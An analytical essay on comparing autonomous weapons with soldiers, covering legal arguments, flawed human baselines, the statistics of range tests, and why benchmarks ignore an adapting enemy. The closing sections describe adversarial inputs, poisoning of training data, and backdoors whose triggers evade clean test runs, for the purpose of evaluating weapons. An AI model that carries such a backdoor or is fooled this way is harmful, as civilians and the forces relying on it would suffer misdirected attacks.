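# Comparing weapons with soldiers when the enemy adapts

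## The claim that weapons can outperform soldiers

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further action by an operator. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations' special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, used this definition in a 2013 report, and the US Department of Defense uses a similar one. Some of these weapons are old. Warships carry the Phalanx, an automatic gun that shoots down incoming missiles, and during the Cold War the United States had the CAPTOR, a deep-water mine that identified submarines by their acoustic signatures and fired a torpedo at any Soviet submarine in range. Others are newer and harder to classify. Russia's Lancet drone circles an area and can strike a preselected target with nobody steering it, but a human normally supervises, and outsiders cannot tell whether it has ever attacked without supervision.

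Since 2013 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of human rights organisations, has pressed for a treaty against autonomous weapons that target people or operate without meaningful human control. Its main objection is ethical. Critics' most common legal objection is that no machine can reliably follow the rules of distinction and proportionality in international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. Distinction requires fighters to direct their attacks only at combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain.

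Defenders answer that the machine should be compared with soldiers, who shoot civilians by mistake and sometimes on purpose. If a machine would do so less often, they argue, an army that cares about civilians should prefer it. The dispute then becomes partly about measurement, because someone has to establish both the machine's errors and the human baseline, meaning the soldiers' measured performance on the same task.

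### Why a robot might do better

The roboticist Ronald Arkin is the most prominent advocate of this view. *Counterpoint* (Arkin, 2015) starts from how badly people behave in war. Arkin writes that atrocities recur in every age and that combat puts young soldiers in situations no human being is built for. Because human conduct sets a low standard, he expects robots to behave better on the battlefield than the people now fighting there, though never perfectly.

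Arkin gives six reasons. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unclear who a target is, accepting a risk that a frightened soldier would not. Designers can leave out anger and frustration. Robots should eventually have better battlefield sensors than human eyes, and they can combine information from more sources faster than a person can. They could also avoid "scenario fulfillment", the habit of fitting new information to a story one already believes. Arkin counts this habit among the reasons the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board in 1988. Finally, a robot working beside soldiers could monitor everyone's conduct and report violations.

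These reasons are not equally strong. No machine fears death, but superior sensors were a forecast when Arkin wrote. Combining more information faster helps only if the information is sound. A robot's reports on its comrades may restrain soldiers, but they do not affect whether the robot picks the right target.

Arkin would be satisfied if robots caused fewer noncombatant casualties than soldiers do. He supports a moratorium until research establishes whether they can, and says he is not averse to a ban if they cannot. Even if they can, he would use them only alongside human troops and for narrow missions, such as clearing rooms, countering snipers or guarding a perimeter in a demilitarised zone. He would also keep them to high-intensity wars between states, where they are less likely to meet civilians than in a counterinsurgency.

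### At least as well as soldiers

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, makes the legal version of the comparison in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). He argues that the relevant question is whether autonomous weapons can comply with humanitarian law at least as well as human soldiers, and he points out that most critics who argue from consequences, including Heyns, accept this. In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), a reply to his critics, he calls compliance "strictly relational", meaning that a state may use an autonomous weapon in a particular combat situation only when the weapon can comply with the law there at least as well as soldiers could.

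The error rate this standard allows depends on how well soldiers would do in the same situation, so a weapon that makes many mistakes may pass and a very good one may fail. The comparison can also support a duty to use the weapon. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires constant care to spare civilians, and Heller reads this as a duty to use the machine if it would reduce civilian casualties.

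Heller does not say that the state bears the burden of proving that its weapon meets the standard, but his scheme comes close to requiring this in practice. He rejects "meaningful human control", the demand that a person watch over each attack in real time, because operators come to trust a reliable machine too much and because nobody can follow a fast swarm. He instead adopts what the engineer M. L. Cummings calls "meaningful human certification". Before the weapon is used, people choose a lawful target or class of targets and make sure that the weapon can carry out that mission at least as well as soldiers. They do this away from the noise and fear of battle, so they should think more clearly than an operator in the middle of it. The drawback is that the scheme depends almost entirely on evidence gathered before the fighting starts.

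Much of Heller's optimism comes from his reading of what the law requires. Soldiers may attack anyone who wears an enemy uniform, and recognising a uniform is a visual task. He argues that recognising surrender is too, because an enemy becomes protected by performing one of a few recognised acts, such as raising his hands or waving a white flag, whatever his private intentions. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) defends autonomous weapons along similar lines, arguing that critics misunderstand distinction and define the weapons too broadly. Heller does accept that reading people sometimes matters. If children are playing with realistic toy guns and a mother looks terrified, he expects a soldier to grasp better than a machine, at least in principle, that this is a game, although a sleepless recruit who has just watched a friend die might not grasp it at all.

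His position on close combat in cities has changed. In 2023 he expected the greater accuracy of autonomous weapons to give them a significant advantage there eventually. In *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* he writes that they may take decades to match soldiers in dense urban fighting, and will "perhaps never" do so. He considers combat in the air and at sea more promising. His earlier article points to the reason: few civilians are near submarines, and missile defence involves machines shooting at other machines. Arkin, another leading defender of the comparison, disagrees about where machines are likely to outperform soldiers, and his list of suitable missions begins with room clearing, a form of close urban combat.

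Arkin's and Heller's standards also measure different things. Arkin refers sometimes to obedience to the law and sometimes to the number of civilian deaths, and a weapon can improve one without improving the other. A lawful attack may kill civilians if their deaths are not excessive relative to the military gain. Suppose that a robot breaks the law as often per attack as a soldier does, but is so cheap and safe to use that commanders order three times as many attacks. It would meet Heller's standard but might well fail Arkin's, because the extra attacks could kill more civilians. The claim that a weapon "outperforms soldiers" is therefore unclear unless the speaker specifies which standard they mean.

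### Objections that a won test would leave standing

Some opponents would reject the weapon however well it performed. Heyns held that a machine cannot do justice to the gravity of a decision to kill, even if it is more accurate than a person. The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus says that one could oppose even a technologically perfect robot that complies fully with the law. Heller replies that the complaint about dignity applies equally to weapons that few people call undignified, since a bomber crew at 25,000 feet never sees its victims either. But he grants that he cannot refute the premise that being killed by a machine is a special wrong.

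A different worry is that there may be nobody to convict if an autonomous weapon kills civilians in a way that nobody intended or foresaw. Heller accepts that such cases will occur, but answers that they already occur with soldiers. A soldier who honestly mistakes an ambulance for a tank and fires on it has committed no war crime, because he lacked the intent. On this view, the question is whether machines would cause more of these blameless killings than soldiers do, which depends on their error rates. In a 2025 reply to Heller, Marta Bo disputes both that machines will achieve unprecedented accuracy compared with humans and that mistakes in war must always leave a gap in accountability. Shany and Shereshevsky, in *Programmed to Obey* (2025), take no position on whether machines can outperform people, since their own argument applies in either case.

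Another objection grows stronger as autonomous weapons improve. A government that can fight without losing soldiers, and while killing fewer civilians on the other side, may go to war more readily. Heller calls this the most persuasive argument against autonomous weapons, though he thinks it applies equally to most weapons of the past century.

These objections don't affect whether a particular claim of superior performance is true. Someone who accepts all of them could still want to know whether the weapon hits the right targets.

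### The record of human error

For a long time nobody had tried to find out systematically. Writing with the political scientist Lena Trabucco, Heller complained that both camps agreed on the comparison and neither had made it. Trabucco and Heller, in *Beyond the Ban* (2022), propose a programme of six steps, which researchers would repeat for each rule of humanitarian law:

1. Identify the cognitive tasks that a combatant, human or machine, must complete in order to comply with the rule.
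2. Establish how well autonomous weapons complete those tasks today.
3. Project how the machines might improve.
4. Establish how well soldiers complete the same tasks today.
5. Determine whether soldiers can improve.
6. Map the situations in which machines should comply better than soldiers, and those in which soldiers should comply better.

They try the first step on two scenes. In one, a civilian truck loaded with building supplies stands in an area where enemy forces operate. The attacker must recognise a vehicle, then a truck, then a civilian truck, and then that its cargo is not ammunition. In the other, a real incident in Afghanistan, women were cutting grass with sickles near the site of earlier attacks. American soldiers saw no headscarves, because the women were carrying the grass in them, and took them for men. The soldiers also mistook the sickles for guns, and they killed one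 of the women and wounded four, all between six and seventeen years old.

To show how common such mistakes are, Trabucco and Heller cite friendly fire in Operation Desert Storm, the 1991 American-led campaign against Iraq. By their figures, it accounted for 24 percent of American casualties and for 27 of the 35 American tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles destroyed. Citing a 2018 report by the analyst Larry Lewis, they also write that human misidentification caused nearly half of all civilian casualties in the war in Afghanistan. Heller's 2023 article also cites an estimate by the legal scholar Gregory McNeal, who attributes 70 percent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq to misidentification.

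A human baseline requires the number of wrong decisions out of all decisions, and no battlefield statistic in either article supplies it. The Desert Storm figure is a share of losses. If friendly fire destroyed 27 of 35 vehicles, everything else, including the Iraqi army, destroyed only eight, so the percentage owes as much to Iraqi weakness as to American confusion. A stronger enemy would have lowered it even if American gunners had made just as many mistakes. The Afghan figures divide up the civilians who died, without counting the times soldiers saw a civilian and correctly held their fire. They also presumably cover only the casualties that one side's forces inflicted, since deaths from insurgents' roadside bombs are not cases of misidentification.

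Experiments provide more direct evidence. Heller describes a study in which police officers had to decide whether to shoot suspects who were either holding a gun or surrendering. Under high anxiety, the officers' wrong responses almost doubled, to nearly 20 percent, which the researchers equated with shooting one in every five surrendering suspects. Another team found that anxiety cut the shooting accuracy of experienced infantrymen by 20 to 40 percent. Students who held a gun were more likely to see guns in other people's hands than students who held a ball. When operators of the Patriot air defence system received conflicting information about aircraft on their screens, they relied on whatever had arrived first, so misleading data caused more errors when it arrived early than when it arrived late. Training helps little, since experienced officers in a simulated ship's control room showed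 the same biases as novices.

This part of the case is strong. Heller is right that many critics assume, without argument, an ideal soldier who sees clearly and reasons coolly under fire, and no such soldier appears anywhere in the research. The evidence for machines is much thinner. Heller's evidence that they can recognise uniforms is a Chinese company's software that sorts photographs of consumer goods, including clothing, into a thousand categories with 94.78 percent accuracy, about the human level. He and Trabucco both cite PatScan, a commercial security scanner with a figure of nearly 95 percent for certain types of gun, as evidence that machines can recognise weapons. Neither article reports how the scanner performed against people who had practised getting past it.

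### The missing opponent

The photograph test is a static benchmark, a test whose inputs do not change in response to the system being tested. A picture of a coat stays the same however good the software becomes at recognising coats, but enemy soldiers have every reason to change what they wear. In war a weapon will also meet adversarial inputs, which somebody has made or altered to cause a mistake. If a Soviet submarine had broadcast a recording of an American one to get past a CAPTOR mine, the recording would have been an adversarial input.

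Arkin's *Counterpoint* does not discuss an enemy who studies the robot. Trabucco and Heller allow in their six steps for the machine and the soldier to improve, but not the enemy. They do address the objection that insurgents could trick a robot by hiding their weapons. They reply that insurgents have tricked soldiers this way for centuries, and that whether soldiers are harder to trick is an empirical question for the research they propose.

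Heller's 2023 article goes further into perfidy, which means feigning a protected status, such as surrender, in order to attack. If soldiers could generally see through it, he argues, perfidy would have died out long ago. He adds that a machine could spot a hand reaching for a rifle as quickly as a soldier could, and could risk waiting longer before firing. The article mentions hacking once, in a footnote quoting a report that lists it with malfunctions and software errors as a possible source of accidents. It does not mention technical countermeasures or spoofing, the feeding of false signals to a sensor. This literature therefore considers an enemy who uses the same old tricks on soldiers and machines, but not one who looks for new tricks that work only on machines.

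That omission gives the critics their best reply. Averages over a fixed set of cases measure how often a weapon fails when nobody is trying to make it fail. An enemy who is losing men to the weapon will try disguises until one works, then use little else. If the software misjudges one scene in a thousand and the enemy can stage that scene at will, the average no longer predicts how often the weapon will fail in battle. The weapon may have fairly outperformed soldiers in every trial and still do worse than they would after a month of war.

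*Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* makes a related but separate criticism. It argues that nobody can directly compare a machine's reliability in the laboratory with a human's, because reliability depends on who is using a system and where. It proposes comparing people using autonomous weapons with people using traditional ones. That is sensible advice, but it would hold even if the enemy never adapted.

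Enemy adaptation also undercuts Trabucco and Heller's recommendation that weapons with poor judgment be allowed to fire only at categories of target that are unquestionably lawful. They say that this would essentially guarantee respect for distinction. It would if the software never put an unlawful target in one of those categories. But an enemy who can make a school bus register as a missile launcher, and who stands to gain from the outrage, can make the weapon attack civilians while following the rule. An enemy who only wants to hide his own launchers does less harm to civilians, because the weapon then fails by not firing.

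The critics' reply does not show that soldiers would do better. The relational standard applies to soldiers too, and an opponent can exploit a soldier whose judgment is swayed by whatever information reaches him first. Settling the question would require testing both against an opponent who tries to exploit them. Heller writes that there is no obvious way to compare humans and machines at recognising perfidy, and adds in the same sentence that there is no reason to believe they differ significantly.

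## What a range test measures

A range test is a trial on a fixed set of targets and conditions that the testers choose. They may park real vehicles on a firing range or show pictures of them. Either way, they count the mistakes, and people who say that a machine outperforms soldiers are usually referring to the resulting error rate.

### General Murray's flash cards

American tank gunners in the Cold War trained on flash cards of NATO and Warsaw Pact equipment. General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, which develops the US Army's future weapons, cited these cards twice in 2021 to argue for artificial intelligence in tanks. At a West Point conference, according to the news site Breaking Defense, he said that a young soldier who identified friend or foe correctly 80 percent of the time counted as ready for battle, and that algorithms the army was testing could reach "about 98.8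 percent accuracy". In a radio interview that July, he used a hypothetical pass mark of 90 percent and said he couldn't imagine an algorithm with the right training data failing to beat it.

Murray's algorithm would identify the vehicle and leave the gunner to decide whether to fire, so he was not proposing an autonomous weapon. He told the West Point audience that a person must take part in any decision to use lethal force against another person. A defender of autonomous weapons would need figures like his, but the two he gave are not comparable. The 80 percent was a pass mark, the lowest score the army would accept, and gunners who all passed might well have averaged 93. The 98.8 percent was presumably an average, and Breaking Defense does not report whether the algorithms were tested on the same cards as the gunners.

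Jatho and Kroll (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for the US Naval Institute, replied to the radio interview with a simpler version of the comparison. They used invented numbers, with the machine right 98 percent of the time and a trained human 88 percent of the time on the same set of test scenarios. Out of 1,000 scenarios, the machine would get 20 wrong and the human 120. They asked whether being better in aggregate makes the machine better in the particular situation an operator faces, with missiles in the air and no time to check.

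Luck could not explain a gap that wide, because with 1,000 cards, chance moves the machine's score by about one percentage point either way and the soldier's by about two. Any objection to the result has to be about which cards were in the deck.

### Average error

Let *x* stand for everything the sensors deliver about one scene, *y* for the correct answer and *f*(*x*) for the machine's answer. Let *P* be the distribution of scenes, meaning a list of everything that can turn up together with how often it does. The loss *L* is 1 when the answer is wrong and 0 when it is right. Average error is the expected loss over *P*:

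*R*(*f*) = E[ *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*) ], with (*x*, *y*) drawn from *P*

Since *L* is either 0 or 1, this is the probability of a mistake on a scene drawn at random. Nobody can observe it directly, so a range test estimates it by drawing a sample of scenes and counting the mistakes.

The formula is easier to use once the scenes are sorted into kinds. If kind *k* makes up a share *p*ₖ of all scenes, and the machine misreads a share *e*ₖ of that kind, then

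*R* = *p*₁*e*₁ + *p*₂*e*₂ + *p*₃*e*₃ + …

The *e* terms belong to the machine. The *p* terms belong to the deck.

Suppose that 950 of the 1,000 cards show vehicles in clear air and 50 show them through dust. The machine reads every clear card correctly and misreads 20 of the 50 dusty ones, an error rate of 40 percent. The soldier misreads 12 percent of each kind. The machine's average error is then 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.40, or 2 percent, and the soldier's is 12 percent, as in Jatho and Kroll's example. If both are sent to a place where half of all encounters happen in dust, the machine's average error rises to 20 percent while the soldier's stays at 12. The ranking flips once dust accounts for more than 30 percent of encounters, even though neither has become better or worse at reading either kind of card.

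A claim such as "98 percent against 88" is incomplete unless it specifies the set of test conditions. The dust in the example is only weather, so a tester who knew where the army was going could have included more dusty trials.

### Who deals the cards

Testers fix *P* through practical decisions, many of which they make for good reasons of cost and safety. The US Army's Ivy Sting 2 exercise is an example. Major General Patrick Ellis, who commands the 4th Infantry Division, told reporters that his soldiers had spent a week training models to recognise "hulks", the old vehicles in the impact area that the army uses for target practice. When the software identifies one as a tank, it generates a fire mission. Ellis said, as ExecutiveGov relayed, that it did well on single targets and that later tests would try several at once. This is a sensible test of whether the link from camera to gun works.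 It is weak evidence about enemy armour, because the testers had picked the vehicles and trained the models on hulks from the same range, and because hulks don't move or take cover.

Testers also choose the scoring, which means they choose *L*. The totals of 20 and 120 mistakes don't distinguish between mistaking friends for enemies and mistaking enemies for friends. If the machine mistook 20 friendly vehicles for enemies and the soldier mistook 120 enemies for friends, the machine endangers its own side, while the soldier mainly endangers himself. A scorer who gave ten penalty points for calling a friend an enemy and one for missing an enemy would give the machine 200 points and the soldier 120. Marta Bo, the lawyer who replied to Heller, argues in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) that developers must train and test a targeting system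 on the people and objects it may not attack as well as on those it may. She adds that they do not always do so, and that many states still find it difficult to train systems to recognise people who are wounded or surrendering.

The proportion of friends to enemies affects how often an alarm is right, even when the machine is equally accurate on both. Suppose it misreads 2 percent of each. On a deck with 500 friends and 500 enemies, it raises 490 correct alarms and 10 false ones, so 98 percent of its alarms are right. With 4,000 friends for every enemy, the same machine raises about 80 false alarms for each real enemy, and almost 99 percent of its alarms are wrong. The machine is still better than the 88 percent soldier, who would raise about 480 false alarms for each real enemy. But a commander who took "98 percent accurate" to mean that 98 percent of alarms were real would be badly wrong.

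Those proportions come from the 2003 Iraq war. The US sent Patriot batteries expecting heavy missile attacks, which would have justified letting the system work largely by itself, but the heavy attacks did not come. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a Defense Science Board task force that counted nine ballistic missile attacks the Patriots might have had to counter in the first 30 days, against 41,000 American and allied aircraft sorties. The task force called this a "4,000-to-1 friendly-to-enemy ratio". On 22 March the system classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, and a Patriot crew, acting on the system's recommendation, shot the jet down and killed both men on board.

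The ratio was only one of the causes. Either the jet's identification transponder or the battery's ability to receive its signal had failed, and the battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Nobody had tried to deceive the radar, but the mix of objects in the sky was different from the one the planners had prepared for.

Testers also decide whether to examine the algorithm alone or together with the people around it. *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a conference session by specialists in military testing. It points out that an algorithm that is right 95 percent of the time may do worse in service than one that is right 90 percent of the time, if users struggle to make up for the first one's gaps and the second works well with its crew. It adds that nobody yet has a reliable way to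 capture this trade-off in a test.

Jatho and Kroll give the example of the USS Vincennes, a warship whose attack on an Iranian airliner Arkin attributes partly to scenario fulfilment. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had reassigned the airliner's original tracking number to a distant fighter jet. When someone asked an operator what the aircraft with the old number was doing, he correctly answered that it was a fighter and that it was descending, so a test of the operator alone would have found no mistake.

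This problem also applies to autonomous weapons, even though nobody operates them after activation. People still tell the weapon where to go and what to look for, and they act on what they believe it can do. The weapon's score does not include their mistakes, while a soldier's results in battle normally include the mistakes of whoever briefed him.

### What 10,000 clean trials rule out

A manufacturer might respond to all this by testing more. Suppose the machine gets through 10,000 scenes without a mistake. If its true average error rate is *p*, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)^10,000, which is 5 percent when *p* is about 0.0003. If the true rate were any higher, a clean run would happen less than one time in twenty, so statisticians say with 95 percent confidence that the average error rate is at most 0.03 percent. After any clean run, dividing three by the number of trials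 gives approximately this upper limit.

This is a strong result, and much better than one could expect of a soldier. It holds only if the trials come from the same distribution the weapon will meet in use, which they did not in the dust example, and if they are independent of each other. If the 10,000 scenes are 100 views each of 100 vehicles, and the machine's success depends mostly on the vehicle, the test is closer to 100 trials than 10,000. With 100 trials, the bound is three divided by 100, or 3 percent, which is a hundred times weaker.

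Even with both conditions met, a clean run leaves room for failures that the machine makes every single time. Take a kind of scene that occurs naturally once in a million, and suppose that the machine always misreads it. The probability that at least one such scene turns up in 10,000 trials is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.01

or about 1 percent. In 99 test programmes out of 100, nobody would ever see the failure. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing it once, the testers would need about three million trials. And as long as they care only about the average, they would have little reason to look. The scene adds one ten-thousandth of a percentage point to average error, which is a three-hundredth of the bound they have already established. Roughly three hundred different scenes of this sort, each one a certain failure, could sit together under that bound.

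In the formula, such a scene has an *e* of 1 and a *p* of one in a million. The *p* stays that small only while nobody chooses the scenes. An enemy can raise it to 1 in the encounters he stages.

The same arithmetic limits tests of soldiers even more, because testers can't put a soldier through 10,000 trials. Helmer and colleagues note that evaluating most AI takes a large number of test points, while a trial with human users might at best attract tens of participants. If none of 30 gunners is fooled by an illusion, the 95 percent bound still allows that nearly 10 percent of all gunners would be. A human baseline therefore usually rests on a far smaller sample than the machine's score, and a test is at least as likely to miss a rare weakness in soldiers. Armies also have long experience of watching soldiers fight, but this helps only where someone recorded what went wrong and how often.

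### The vendor's percentage

In 2023 Heller relied on two accuracy figures, 94.78 percent for software that sorts pictures of products and "nearly 95%" for a scanner that detects weapons. Schwarz and Renic, two scholars of the ethics of war who replied to him in the same journal, traced the first figure to publicity from Malong Technologies, which makes the software. They traced the second to a promotional video by Patriot One, which designed and makes the scanner to find concealed weapons in places like shopping malls and hotels. Schwarz and Renic object that both companies profit when people believe the numbers. They add that even correct figures of this kind come from very limited settings, and that others then apply them to war without asking whether they still hold.

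The conflict of interest is a reason to check a figure, but it doesn't show that the figure is wrong. The second objection would hold even if an independent laboratory had confirmed both numbers. A shopping mall and a catalogue of consumer goods each have their own *P*, and it isn't obvious whether a score on the catalogue overstates or understates how well the software would recognize uniforms. Sorting pictures into a thousand categories is in one way harder than deciding whether a man is wearing a particular uniform, because a blind guess succeeds one time in a thousand instead of one time in two. Malong's software might do better than 94.78 percent on uniforms, or much worse on uniforms covered in mud, and the figure doesn't help us decide which is more likely.

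In *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller largely concedes the point about vendors. He agrees that corporate claims deserve strong skepticism, and writes that states must not leave it to companies to carry out the legal review that the First Additional Protocol requires for new weapons. He also says that the burden of showing that the machine matches soldiers always lies on the state that wants to use it. Since a promotional video would hardly meet that burden, this position is more demanding than his 2023 article suggests.

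Heller concedes less to Bo. She objects that an accuracy rate is based on a sample of data and may not show how the model will behave in new circumstances, which war constantly produces. Heller replies that the same problem applies to soldiers, since no army can train them for everything they may meet. He also argues that machines have the advantage. They can train on more situations because they don't eat or sleep, and their trainers don't have to recreate fear, which no exercise can do realistically for humans.

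Heller has a good point about fear, and it means that a range test can overstate human performance too. A gunner who reads flash cards at a desk is calm. In one study Heller cites, anxiety nearly doubled police officers' wrong responses. If combat doubled the mistakes of the soldier in Jatho and Kroll's example, his accuracy would fall from 88 percent to 76.

Heller's point about quantity is weaker. A million training scenes help with the kinds of scene somebody thought to include, and Bo is worried about the others. Heller is right that Bo needs to show that performance drops more for machines than for people when conditions change, and her essay offers no measurements of this. But Heller also needs evidence for the symmetry he claims, because both sides could meet unfamiliar scenes and still differ in how many more mistakes they make.

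Bo also asks how anyone can compare weapons with soldiers when statistics on human targeting errors are lacking and states have not agreed what error rate, perhaps 50 percent or 70, would make a weapon unlawful. Heller's standard avoids the second problem because it requires only that the machine do at least as well as soldiers. It makes the first problem worse, because no one can tell whether a machine meets that standard without a figure for human error. Heller points to psychological experiments and to extensive records of how accurately soldiers shoot. The experiments are relevant. The shooting records measure whether a soldier hits what he aims at, which matters for civilians nearby, but they don't measure whether he chose the right target.

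### Unfamiliar pictures

Researchers have tested how people and machines cope when the pictures change, though with photographs of ordinary things. Jatho and Kroll rely on two such studies. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), by Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues, uses a large collection of labelled photographs that was for years the standard test of image recognition. A classifier should score about as well on new pictures from the same source as on the old ones. The models scored lower on the new pictures, but the human participants did not. Jatho and Kroll attribute this to such models learning too much about the details of the test and too little about the general rules behind it.

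*Generalization in Humans and Deep Neural Networks* (2018), by Robert Geirhos and colleagues, found that people coped with distorted images far better than neural networks did. Jatho and Kroll describe the military equivalents of these distortions: dirt or rain on a lens, electrical noise in a video feed, and parts of a picture lost to a bad radio link. A model trained on one distortion could equal or beat people on that distortion, but the training did not carry over to others. In terms of the formula, the training had lowered one *e* and left the others unchanged.

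These findings explain why Jatho and Kroll object to a chart in the 2019 *Economic Report of the President*, which compared the error rate of image classifiers with a human error rate and presented as fact that machines had overtaken people in 2015. They read the research as showing that machines were still far from doing so in 2022. The disagreement is partly about wording. A machine can beat people on one fixed collection of photographs without having overtaken them at recognising things, and the chart's title, which refers to image classification by "Artificial Intelligence and Humans", does not distinguish between the two.

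Jatho and Kroll sometimes take this point too far. They write that human recognition and a target-recognition algorithm are not directly comparable, because a person also understands why something might be a target and has some sense of his own uncertainty. That is a good reason to doubt that the cards cover a gunner's whole job, but not to discard the scores. If a person and an algorithm both have to say whether the vehicle on the card is a Soviet tank, their answers can be compared, and a score of 98 is better than a score of 88.

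The two studies are also old for this field. Developers have since trained much larger models on far more varied pictures, which is the obvious remedy for both weaknesses, so the gap found in 2018 or 2020 may no longer be the same size, though it has not necessarily closed for weapons. In January 2026 the Modern War Institute (2026), a research centre at West Point, maintained that machine-learning algorithms identify patterns reliably only in environments consistent with their training, and that they can exceed people in the scale of what they process but not necessarily in accuracy. This is a general judgement, not a measurement. To rebut it for a particular weapon, a state would have to test the weapon and its soldiers on scenes that the developers had never seen, and then again with the kinds of dirt, noise and bad weather that they had left out of the training.

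The engineer M. L. Cummings, from whom Heller takes the idea of certification, calls an algorithm "brittle" if it fails outside a narrow set of assumptions. Cummings traces the problem to training data with too many images from one vantage point and too few from others. Makers of driverless cars can film more pedestrians, but it is much harder for military developers to get pictures of Russian or Chinese missile launchers from every angle, so they increasingly generate artificial images from the real ones they have.

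In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence officer in the US Air Force, described a recent test in which an experimental target-recognition program proved brittle, Defense One reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program did well on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. The air force then switched to another sensor, used to look for several missiles from almost directly above. The program was now right only about 25 percent of the time, but its stated confidence remained at 90 percent. Simpson blamed the training data that the air force had supplied.

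Air Force Times later wrote that the program had scored 25 percent "in real conditions", but Defense One's account describes a test in which the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together. The test therefore can't show which change lowered the score. It also can't show that soldiers would have done better, because the account mentions no human analysts who looked at the same two sets of images. An analyst who had only seen missiles from the side might also have struggled.

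The program's false confidence is more worrying than its 25 percent accuracy. Arkin's first argument for robots was that they can risk holding their fire when it is unclear who a target is. That requires a machine that can detect its own uncertainty. If a weapon were to fire only when its confidence was at least 90 percent, and its confidence stayed at 90 percent while its accuracy fell to 25, the safeguard would let nearly everything through. A test limited to the first sensor would have found no problem with either the accuracy or the safeguard. A different view of the missiles was enough to cause the failure, even though nobody was hiding them or altering their appearance to fool the program.

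## What changes when an enemy chooses the inputs

An enemy can repaint his missiles, cover them, park them beside a school or set out wooden decoys, though he can't choose the angle from which an aircraft photographs them. Average error doesn't account for these choices, because it is calculated over a fixed distribution of scenes, *P*.

### Worst-case error

Suppose that a scene *x* shows a missile launcher, so that the correct answer *y* is "launcher". Let *A*(*x*) be the set of all scenes the enemy could turn it into with the materials, skill and time he has. The set includes *x* itself, because he can always leave things as they are. The launcher must still work afterwards, so *y* stays the same. Worst-case error is

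*W*(*f*) = E[ max *L*(*f*(*x*′), *y*) ]

where the maximum runs over every *x*′ in *A*(*x*), and (*x*, *y*) comes from *P* as before. The maximum is 1 whenever at least one version of the scene causes a mistake. *W* is therefore the share of scenes for which the enemy has a trick that works.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences against such tricks, gives this formula for a special case in which the attacker may alter a picture only slightly, for instance by shifting each pixel no more than a fixed amount. The guide admits that real attackers face no such limit, and gives the example of malicious software, whose maker can change the program as much as he likes if it still does its damage. A launcher under a tarpaulin is more like the malicious software, because the tarpaulin changes nearly every pixel and the launcher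 still works.

Average error can never exceed worst-case error, because the enemy can always leave the scene alone. But a low average does not limit the worst case. Suppose the machine always misreads a launcher with an orange stripe, which rarely occurs by chance. An enemy with orange paint can make the machine misread every launcher, so worst-case error on launchers is 100 percent. Ruling this out would require an average error of exactly zero over a distribution that includes every scene the enemy can produce, and no finite number of trials can establish that.

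Worst-case error is also much harder to measure. Testers can estimate an average from a few hundred or a few thousand random scenes. To find the worst case, they would have to search all of *A*(*x*), which Carlini and colleagues say is usually impossible in practice. If a red team (testers who play the enemy and search for failures) finds tricks that work on 40 percent of scenes, then *W* is at least 40 percent. If it finds none, *W* may be low, or the team may have missed something. A long and competent search that finds nothing is still useful, because a mistake that a determined opponent can't cause on purpose is unlikely to happen by accident.

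This comparison works only if we specify what belongs in *A*(*x*). An enemy with no limits could build a launcher that looks like a school bus from every side, and the soldier's worst-case error would then be 100 percent too.

### Describing the enemy

A threat model sets these limits by stating what the enemy wants, what it knows, what it can change, how much it can spend and how often it can try. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a claim that a system resists attack is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. They divide the threat model into goals, knowledge and capabilities, and NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses the same three headings in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. In war, cost and the number of tries deserve separate treatment because they largely determine how often the enemy uses a trick.

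An attacker may not need to know much about a system to fool it. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a study for the research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues attacked a small image classifier that classified 73 percent of ordinary pictures correctly. An attacker who knew every parameter cut its accuracy to 8 percent, and one who knew neither its design nor its training data, and had to practise on a substitute, cut it to 18 percent. They warn that results from such a simple model may not carry over to military systems. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to assume that the enemy knows how the system works, as cryptographers have done since the nineteenth century. That assumption is reasonable for weapons, because an enemy can study the parts of those that crash or fail to explode.

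NIST lists six capabilities an attacker may have, among them control over the training data, the source code and the inputs the finished system meets. Practically every enemy has some control over the inputs, because he decides how his own soldiers and vehicles look. Tampering with the training data takes more access. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, a legal study of countermeasures against military AI, illustrates such tampering with a hypothetical squad. Insurgents slip a rule into the squad's training course that tells soldiers to rush to the centre of any room with a red carpet, and then place gunmen along the walls. Real soldiers, Kwik remarks, would ask the instructor about the rule, but a model learns it with the rest of its data.

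The enemy can also plant a backdoor, which makes the weapon respond to a trigger he has chosen. The weapon performs normally until he displays the trigger, so 10,000 trials without it would not reveal the backdoor. Kwik notes that even the Pentagon has used gig workers to label data for its drones, which could let outsiders tamper with the data. Ordinary hacking may be easier than any of these methods. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) reports that cyber attacks on a system's AI components are often more practical than mathematically designed inputs, provided the attacker can get into the network.

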